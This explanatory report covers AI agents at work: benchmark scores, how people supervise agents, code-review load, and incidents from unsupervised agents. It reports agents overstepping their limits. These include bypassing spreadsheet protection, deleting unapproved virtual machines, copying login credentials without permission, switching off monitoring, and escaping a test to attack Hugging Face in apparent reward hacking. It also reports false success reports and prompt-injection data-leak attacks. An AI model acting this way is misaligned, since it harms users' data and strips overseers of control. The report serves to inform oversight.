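Better models account for only part of the improvement. The first agents had one hour for each project and little suitable software. The agents in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

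The Center for AI Safety obtained these scores with coding agents. It ran the Anthropic models in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in Codex, adding only a tool for looking at the screen and clicking. So the software that programmers use every day can also produce jewellery designs and animated advertisements, though they are usually not good. The Center published three of Fable 5's projects as examples and says a client would not have accepted any of them as finished work.

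The index is a hard test of whether coding skill carries over, because it is weighted towards work that evaluators can see or hear, such as 3D models, video and music. It leaves out server software, which would suit coding agents much better, and any work that requires talking to the client.

### Using a computer like a person

Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an older test of computer use. Tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes and mostly involve one program. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a median of about 1.6 hours and often involve several programs and websites.

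To file the expense claim, the agent has to read a guide to the company's rules, enter the costs in an old web portal, and match receipts in the email account with payments at the bank. It has to get the employee's details from an earlier claim, the only place they appear. While it is working, an email arrives that changes what it should do. One piece of evidence is inconsistent, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about it.

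The test checks an average of 27 points per task. Opus 4.8 got everything right in 20.6% of the tasks, and its average score with partial credit was 54.8%. Since completed tasks count as 100%, it must have averaged about 43% on the others ((54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4). GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and averaged 49.5% with partial credit, which works out to 42% on the tasks it didn't complete. Opus 4.8 therefore completed more tasks, but the two models scored about the same on the ones they didn't complete.

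OpenAI has since reported a score of 72.6% for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but that includes partial credit, so it can't be compared with the 20.6%. Astra would have completed about 52% of the tasks if it also averaged 43% on those it did not finish, but only about 32% if it averaged 60% on them. An expense claim with one wrong account code gets a high partial score, but the accounts department may still send it back.

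XLANG Lab found that the agents rarely failed because they couldn't click or program. They forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Recovering from mistakes took up less than 7% of their activity. They did worst when they had to work out something that wasn't in the instructions, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting sources, or notice that the situation had changed.

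A habit of solving everything with code could also do harm. GPT-5.5 used code or direct file access for 78% of its work, while the slightly older Opus 4.7 divided its work about equally between code and the screen. In one task, both models had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet while colleagues kept changing the rules by chat. GPT-5.5 bypassed the spreadsheet's protection by editing the underlying file directly, and it overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval.

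### The latest results on professional work

Agents' Last Exam tests professional work that may not require clicking. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), it has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 fields. Agents use real software through the screen and a command line. Automatic checks or AI judges then compare the files the agents produce with a hidden reference.

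Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results for models, including some from autumn 2026, on 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. Only four tasks separate first and fourth place, so the order means little. Kimi, Opus and Astra all ran in coding harnesses. As in OSWorld 2.0, the agents got much of the work right without finishing it. Gemini's average score was 77.4%, over 30 points higher than its pass rate.

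These scores show that agents built for programming can do a good deal of other professional work, but not how much of that ability comes from programming. Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index and OSWorld 2.0, and also on FrontierCode, Cognition's test of whether maintainers would accept an agent's code. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model can be better at everything because its developer trained it longer. Developers now also train models directly on office tasks, as Reflection did with Beam. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give one of two copies of a model extra reinforcement learning on code, then test both on the same office work.

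### Which tasks are likely to go well?

Outside software, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. In February 2026, the best scores were 30% on two-hour tasks (APEX-Agents), 74% on seven-hour tasks (GDPval) and about 4% on 29-hour projects (the Remote Labor Index). Agents did no worse on the Remote Labor Index's long projects than on its short ones. Brand and Burnham think many of these projects take people so long because they involve a lot of fiddly detail, which a program can often produce quickly. But in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. The longer tasks there probably contain more facts that have to stay consistent.

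Three other properties of a task predict success better. One is whether the agent can check the result while it works. In Odoo, the agent corrected the errors that the software reported but missed those it could find only by checking the rulebook. Logos and advertisements are exceptions. They were among the first freelance projects that agents completed, even though no automatic check can determine whether a logo is good. But an image generator can produce a logo in a single step, so there are no earlier mistakes to build on.

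Agents are also more likely to succeed when they have all the information they need and nothing contradicts that information. The high scores on GDPval fit this, as do the failures in OSWorld 2.0 when a fact was only in an old claim or a new message. The difference between GDPval and APEX-Agents is weaker evidence for this because the two tests also differ in difficulty and grading.

The third property is that few rules apply and all of them are stated. An employee knows without being told that damaged boards stay in the warehouse or that a certain customer always pays late. Writing such things down helps, but the Odoo agent ignored written rules when there were many of them.

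The user can sometimes change these properties. If the person with the 40 receipts also provides the credit card statement and asks for the two totals to match, the euro amount in the dollar column will make them differ, and the agent will have an error to look for.

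## How do people supervise agents, and when is checking worth the cost?

New users mostly supervise an agent by approving its actions one at a time. With experience, more of them let it run and interrupt it when necessary. Neither method ensures that anyone judges the work carefully. In one experiment, paid testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands. At a company that doubled its output with AI, the share of code changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Checking is worthwhile when a failure would do serious damage and the check has a reasonable chance of finding it.

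### From approving every step to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions in Claude Code and in other companies' software that runs on Claude. The median turn in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the longest turns got much longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

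The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests the decline may be due to newcomers, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or to people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. People with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. These trends are compatible because users who turn off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command, so they have to interrupt it.

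Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. Some probably are, but many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to supply missing technical information or correct something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more input. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, we can't tell whether the user was following the work.

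Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help only if they come at the right moments, and Anthropic did not establish whether they do.

In other companies' software, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, such as an instruction or an approval. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, only 67% did. Approving each step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked them as having human involvement when they had none.

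### Could models handle more autonomy than people give them?

Anthropic thinks agents can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". One of its arguments is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. If people had already been using each model to its limit, a better model should have lengthened the turns at once. The growth may also have been steady because people need weeks to find out what a new model can do, but that delay would itself be a temporary overhang.

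Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, and they intervened 3.3 times per session, down from 5.4. But Anthropic released better models during those months, so its staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. That would not show that the earlier models could have done more alone.

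The third argument compares these turns with METR's tests. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure measures how long a person would work, while the turn length measures how long the agent worked. An agent that finishes a five-hour task in 42 minutes would fit both figures, so there may be no gap between them.

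Test conditions are also simpler than real use. METR's tasks involve no human interaction, and mistakes such as deleting a database have no consequences outside the test. Real users often leave out something the agent needs, and supplying it is their most common reason for interrupting the agent.

Agents could probably work with more autonomy on software that has good tests, as the rewriting of Bun suggests. But Anthropic's study doesn't show how often the long turns ended in correct work, so we can't use it to judge how much more autonomy would be safe. Anthropic also earns more when agents do more work.

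### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

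The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and continued to grow with use. By April 2026, the estimated increase was about 46%. The developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

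The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company had favourable conditions, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. In projects from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Much of the reviewing moved to AI:

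| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. By the percentages in the table, people commented on 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310, so they reviewed more pull requests thoroughly. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

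The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to change in two years.

Other projects show a similar change in reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, they found no such gap. At their company, people reviewed a smaller share of all changes.

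### Much more code, few more releases

Merged changes are only a step toward finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to follow the effect of AI through to the finished product. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

| Output | With AI tools, compared with without |
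|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of a program that its developers have packaged for people to use. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work autonomously on a remote server, because these agents cannot release software. The 180% rise in commits does include them. Without them, the rise is 140%, still far more than the rise in releases.

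Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, meaning that more of one can barely make up for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let x be the amount of code and h the amount of human work on it, both starting at 1 and counting equally:

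output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If agents double the amount of code and people do the same amount of work, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

The number of releases may understate the gain, since each release may now contain more improvements. It also doesn't show whether anyone uses the software, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces as well. The number of new apps had grown overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, where even a small program may be valuable.

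### Do people understand what the agent made?

Reviewing is slow partly because the reviewer has to understand code they didn't write. With agents, this applies even to the person who asked for the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

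The students with the agent finished faster, and their games met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code, such as what a certain function was for, without looking at the full program. The agent users did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average agent user scored lower than about 79% of the chatbot users.

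In a final task, the students had to add features to their game without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better than the chatbot users, although they started with better code. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that the agent users' weaker understanding cancelled much of that advantage. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot users did better.

One student who had used the agent said, "I didn't have to think at all." How the agent users reviewed its edits also seems to matter. Those who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while those who accepted them by sending the next request answered 62%. But the groups had only seven and six students, and the file-by-file reviewers had also done better on an earlier web programming test. Even they scored below the average chatbot user.

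The students knew they understood less with the agent, but still preferred it. That is a sensible choice for a game they would never touch again, but their lack of understanding would be a problem if they had to judge a later change by the agent or explain the program to a customer. The experiment used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and the students did not know they would be asked questions afterward. Professionals who expect to maintain their code might read it more carefully.

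### Should people stop reviewing agents' code?

Monperrus argues that independent agents should review most code changes, and that people should review only risky changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. In his view, a person who reviews an agent's code usually approves it because it looks right and passes the tests, which gives a false sense of security. The review queue also grows as agents improve, and developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working time on reviews.

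Some companies go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Data from He and colleagues support Monperrus's description of human reviewers. As the load grew, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that were reversed stayed steady, which is some evidence that a company can move reviewing to AI without immediate harm. But people at the company still reviewed 68% of changes, so the study doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.

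The evidence that agents can take over is weaker. Monperrus relies partly on their high scores on SWE-bench, but METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. He also concedes that an agent may miss mistakes that a similar model tends to make. Using several different models would reduce this risk, though they may have learned some of the same habits from the same public code.

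Reviewing also spreads knowledge through a team. Monperrus thinks agents can do this better by explaining code on demand, but explanations help only people who read them and think about them. Balepur and colleagues' agent summarized each set of edits for its users, who still understood their programs less well than students who had written more of the code themselves.

Monperrus's proposal is reasonable for a small change that has good tests and is easy to reverse, because I expect a human approval without comment to add very little there. It is much less convincing when nobody has tests for the behaviour that matters. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) found that agents took part in far more of the work in 2026 than in 2025, but that people remained accountable for the result.

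### When the user can't read the commands

The people in these studies could all read at least some code, but people who can read a command often approve it without reading it. Anthropic commissioned a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

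The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in a low number. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, but he agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't keep them safe.

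Someone who can't read commands is unlikely to do better, and may also grant more permission than they realise. Many programmers let Claude Code run any Python code without asking. Since the agent can write its own Python programs, this permission covers nearly everything it might do, but someone who has never programmed has no reason to suspect that.

Such users can judge a plan more easily, because it is written in ordinary language and they see it before the work begins. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some may reject a plan only because they have changed their minds about what they want, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands.

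People can also check the result if they know the subject. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, had Claude Code update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, the agent collected new data, analysed them and drafted a new paper with little help. Hall then hired a graduate student to check the work by hand, who found that the agent had missed some of the data and miscoded some of the rest. Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision by someone with doctoral-level training.

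A reader without that training could have checked the finished tables for hours and found nothing wrong. Outside software, checking the work may take almost as much expertise as doing it. Knowing the task therefore matters for supervising an agent, as it did for succeeding with one in Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions.

### When does a check pay for itself?

Suppose an agent does a job correctly with probability p, and a failure that nobody catches costs L. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. A check that costs c and catches a fraction d of the failures reduces the expected loss to (1 − d)(1 − p)L, but the user has to pay c every time. The check is therefore worth making if

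d(1 − p)L > c

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and a check costs $5, which is ten minutes of work at $30 an hour. If a failure costs $20, the expected loss is $1 per job, so even a perfect check would cost $4 more than it saves on average. If a failure costs $5,000, the expected loss is $250, and a check that catches more than 2% of failures is worth its cost.

| Failures the check catches | Expected saving if a failure costs $20 | Expected saving if a failure costs $5,000 |
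|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $250.00 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $125.00 |
| 13.6% (the testers' average) | $0.14 | $34.00 |
| 5% (the testers after 50 prompts) | $0.05 | $12.50 |

The last two rows only illustrate the harm from inattention. The testers were looking at dangerous commands, and people may be better or worse at spotting a wrong figure in a report.

Every amount in the right-hand column is more than $5, so even a careless check is better than none when $5,000 is at stake. But if someone can spend the same ten minutes on a check that catches half the failures, they save an average of $125 instead of $12.50. The best check is the one with the largest difference between d(1 − p)L and c.

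A cheaper check can also make small jobs worth checking. Comparing all 40 receipts with the spreadsheet might take 20 minutes, or $10 of someone's time. Comparing the spreadsheet's total with the credit card statement takes about a minute, or $0.50. If 5% of jobs fail, each failure costs $20, and the quick check catches 80% of failures, it saves an average of $0.80 per job, which is more than it costs. The full comparison costs more than it saves. The quick check would miss two errors that cancel out, or a hotel bill in the wrong category.

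The rule leaves out two costs. A failure caught in time still has to be fixed, so L should be the cost of an undetected failure minus the cost of that fix. Checks may also raise false alarms. If the user sends back 10% of correct work and loses $10 each time, that adds nearly $1 to the average cost of a check.

Users rarely know p either. Carefully checking 20 similar jobs and finding no failures doesn't establish that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 jobs without a failure (0.86^20). To rule out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence, a user would need about 60 jobs without a failure. This assumes that the next job resembles the earlier ones and that the checks would have found any failure.

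The loss also depends on when the check happens. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in other companies' software were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who checks just before those steps has few decisions to make and can still correct the work easily. With the receipts, the person would compare the totals before the expense claim goes to the accounts department, while a euro amount in the dollar column can still be fixed in the spreadsheet.

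## What goes wrong when agents act unsupervised, and which safeguards help?

Agents that act unsupervised have deleted files their users needed, exposed private data and done things nobody had authorised. Text written by strangers can also steer an agent into misusing its access. The most dependable safeguards are limits the agent can't remove and backups it can't reach, because neither relies on the model making the right choice. The losses fall mostly on users, and sometimes on people who never chose to use an agent.

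### How Codex deleted people's files

Within about a week of GPT-5.6's release in July 2026, two users publicly complained of losing data. According to *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac. The software developer Bruno Lemos lost his production database, which a live product runs on.

OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. Willison (2026), in *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, quotes the explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, a lead developer of Codex. Most of the deletions happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing what `$HOME` stands for. On a Mac, `$HOME` normally stands for the folder that contains all of a user's documents, photos and settings. The model then deleted `$HOME` by mistake,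 and with it the user's real files.

This explanation fits what happened to Shumer's Mac better than what happened to Lemos's database, since few people keep a production database in their home folder. Sottiaux described only the most common cause, so there may be others.

Codex's default sandbox would normally have blocked such a command, because it lets the agent write only in its working folder. But users can switch the sandbox off. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report on an earlier model, they can also approve running a command outside the sandbox with full access if it fails inside. Someone who approves every request therefore has much less protection than the default would give.

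According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even when users choose the unprotected mode. The company promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer settings.

OpenAI had measured a related weakness before the release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the agent must complete a task without overwriting changes and data that testers have planted in its workspace. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, left them intact 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model completed the task correctly and left the data intact in only 44% of attempts. OpenAI had added cautious instructions to the prompt for earlier models, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without needing such instructions, so that the model could work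 more independently.

The testers designed these tasks to provoke the mistake, so 17% is not the rate in ordinary use. But even a very low rate can affect many people. If each of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work gave the agent one job a week and one job in a million destroyed something important, 35 people would lose data every week.

### Why sandboxes need backups

A sandbox doesn't prevent mistakes inside the folders it lets the agent change. The investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary office files. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that it deleted a folder with more than 15,000 photos from the past 15 years. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes Claude's explanation that its script had deleted the folder after Claude mistook it for a separate, empty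 one. The photos were among the files Davidov had asked Claude to organise, so a sandbox could not have protected them.

Other users have had similar accidents with Claude. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his entire syllabus when he asked it to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He posted about it on 6 November 2026, according to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*. The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home folder while building a protection against accidental deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The fourth case in the table, from TechRadar's *I broke something*, is based on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared.

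| User | What the user asked for | What Claude deleted | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov | Organise a desktop | 15 years of family photos | Copies in iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days |
| Baude | Update page numbers in old lecture notes | His current syllabus and a year of notes | Copies of everything in Dropbox |
| Guillemot | Write a script that safely removes temporary files | 700 GB, including a week's work | Most of the data, scattered across code histories and logs |
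| A developer on Reddit | Repair copies of some software and leave the originals alone | About 48,000 original files | A list of file names without their contents |

Davidov could not find the photos in the Trash, because files an agent deletes from the command line don't go there. His Mac's backup program did not help either, and he learned about the iCloud function only when he called Apple.

The developer on Reddit had told the agent to work on copies, which was a sensible precaution, but the copied folder contained 614 links to the original files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the links and deleted the originals. It also destroyed the repository's stored history, which was on the same computer. A sandbox restricted to the copied folder should have stopped this, because the originals were outside it. A second copy of the repository on another service would have greatly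 reduced the loss.

A backup therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't change or delete files. Baude got the notes back from Dropbox, but after the deletion Claude had offered to try restoring them through the browser. An agent that can sign in to a backup service to restore files may also be able to delete the backup. A service that synchronises files can copy a deletion to every device, so it works as a backup only if it keeps older versions.

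Guillemot's case shows that a safeguard can introduce new risks. Anthropic's harness classed his script as risky and switched the job from Claude Fable to Opus 5 and then to the weaker Opus 4.8. In its test, Opus 4.8 identified the home folder as something the script must not delete. But it had used the same variable name in the test and in the clean-up afterwards, so the clean-up deleted the home folder. Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have noticed the clash, but we can't tell because Fable never ran that test.

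In Davidov's and Baude's cases, Claude itself reported the deletion. That is better than the false reports of success common in office work, and it matters when a service keeps deleted files for only 30 days.

### Private data that leaves the computer

Backups don't help if an agent exposes data, because someone else then has a copy. In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab examined the data sent over the internet by Grok Build, a command-line coding agent from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now also called SpaceXAI).

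The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports that Grok Build sent whole repositories, including their history, to xAI's cloud storage. In one test, the model needed about 192 kilobytes of traffic, but the tool uploaded 5.10 gigabytes of files the model had never read. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* adds that the uploads included files the agent had instructions not to open and passwords stored with the code, although xAI had advertised that the tool did not transmit code. According to Willison, one person who ran it in his home folder saw it upload his password manager's database, documents and photos.

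The harness, not the model, made the uploads through a separate connection, so telling the model to leave a file alone had no effect on them. A sandbox around the agent's commands would not have stopped them either, because the harness runs outside the sandbox. Cereblab discovered the uploads by measuring network traffic, which few users would know how to do.

xAI responded that it had kept data by default during the early test period and had respected the choice of users who switched this off. It ended the default on 12 July, promised to delete everything it had collected, and published the program's source code. Outsiders can now inspect what the program sends, but the code doesn't show whether xAI deleted the old data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) points out that developers might have to replace any passwords and access keys that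 had been in their repositories.

Codex's sandbox also restricts reading less than writing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* explains that the agent can read files outside the workspace. The main protection against leaking those files is the lack of internet access. If a user turns on internet access or connects an email account, the agent could send their contents elsewhere.

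Data can also leak through a connector that works as intended. Andrew Ambrosino, the lead engineer of OpenAI's desktop app, lets his agent use his email, Slack account and phone. He told TechCrunch that a document the agent wrote for him might inadvertently include information from a private message that should not be shared. He added that this had not yet caused him trouble, and he accepts the risk for his work, as Cadena 3's *OpenAI avanza en la creación de agentes de IA* also reports.

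His admission is useful because he knows the product well and has no reason to exaggerate its faults. Results from the CI-Work benchmark suggest that the problem is common. Agents leaked sensitive information at rates between 16% and 51% on its 125 simulated company tasks, according to daily.dev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data*. More capable models leaked more, and so did agents told to search thoroughly. This may be because an agent that finds more material has more chances to use something it shouldn't.

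Suppose a manager asks her agent to summarize a project for a client. The agent finds the budget, the schedule and a message in which a colleague explains that he missed a deadline because he was ill. The message is relevant, and the agent has no technical reason to treat it differently from the budget, but a person would usually know not to mention the illness to the client.

Narrower access is the simplest protection. If the manager gives the agent only the project folder, it can't quote her colleague's private message. But it may also miss an agreed schedule change recorded only in Slack. She can add the change herself, but the agent saves her less time if she has to look for such facts.

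### When an email contains instructions

Unlike the cases so far, prompt injection is a deliberate attack, in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent will read. It works because the harness puts the user's request and the contents of emails, web pages and files into the same prompt. Developers label the sources and train the model to obey the user rather than a web page, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

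The danger is greatest when an agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send information out. If it reads only the user's own notes, an attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it has no access to private data, there is little to steal, and if it can't send anything, the attacker can't get the data out. An agent that handles a person's email usually meets all three conditions, because anyone can write to the address, the mailbox contains private information, and sending messages is part of the job.

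Even the agent with the 40 receipts reads text written by strangers. A receipt could include an instruction to find bank statements and send them somewhere. If the agent can reach only the receipts folder and has no internet access, the worst result is probably a spoiled spreadsheet. The same instruction could do much more harm if the user has connected an email account and given the agent access to the whole home folder.

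heise online's *ShadowLeak* reports that the security company Radware told OpenAI on 18 June 2025 that attackers could make a ChatGPT agent leak personal data from emails. In mid-July, before the fix, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users that a malicious email could cause the model to leak data. OpenAI took about six weeks to fix the weakness and officially marked it as solved on 3 September.

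Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. The GPT-5.6 system card gives these scores, in which 100% means that the model resisted every attack in the test:

| Model | Attacks through connectors | Stronger attacks through search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |
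| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The perfect scores cover only attacks that OpenAI already knew about, but real attackers can change their text until something works. The last column is therefore more informative, and it shows that about 9% of attacks still succeeded against Sol, the strongest model. Terra is cheaper and less capable but did better than Sol, so a more capable model isn't automatically safer.

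A 9% failure rate is high when an attacker can target many people. If 1,000 agents read an email that worked on 9% of them, the attack would succeed about 90 times. The test attacks are probably stronger than most attacks users receive, and a product's other safeguards may stop some that get past the model. Even so, users who connect their email and bank account can't assume the model will recognise every attack.

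The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* quotes Altman's 2025 advice to give an agent only the access a task requires. Someone could let one agent read incoming email without access to other accounts, and use another, with no access to email, for household finances. Products can also enforce such limits. OpenAI, for example, gives dots read-only access while they look for work in the background. A hidden instruction might still distort what such an agent reports to its user, but extracting data would be harder.

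The agent may also be able to send data through a route that nobody intended. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the security company Check Point showed ChatGPT could fetch a victim's emails through a connected account and pass them to an attacker's session. OpenAI has closed this route. Check Point warns that similar systems may have the same kind of flaw and that each additional connected app exposes more data.

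### When an agent goes beyond its task

An agent can also exceed its authority when there is no attacker and no error in its code. OpenAI's system card describes a case inside the company in which a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, labeled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. The agent could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It shut down programs running on those machines and deleted working folders, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

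In another case, a job could not read its files in the cloud. The agent searched for stored login details, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but had not allowed it to move login details.

This behaviour is close to what makes agents useful. When the agent with the receipts found that a program was missing, it looked for another way and installed the program. Sol also looked for another way when it lacked access to some files. The user had authorised the first workaround but not the second, and an error message doesn't show whether a workaround is authorised. OpenAI reports that Sol tends to treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. The company suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause, and found the problem more pronounced when the model had standing instructions to keep going.

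To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI replayed parts of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using simulated tools. Another model rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off monitoring. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI says the rate remained low. OpenAI has never seen Sol reach level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's wishes. OpenAI's employees often use the highest reasoning settings, so the results may not apply to ordinary customers. The company still advises people to supervise the model during long coding tasks.

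The most serious cases happened in the companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and spent several days attacking the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed focused mainly on how the test was scored, which resembles reward hacking on a much larger scale. Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

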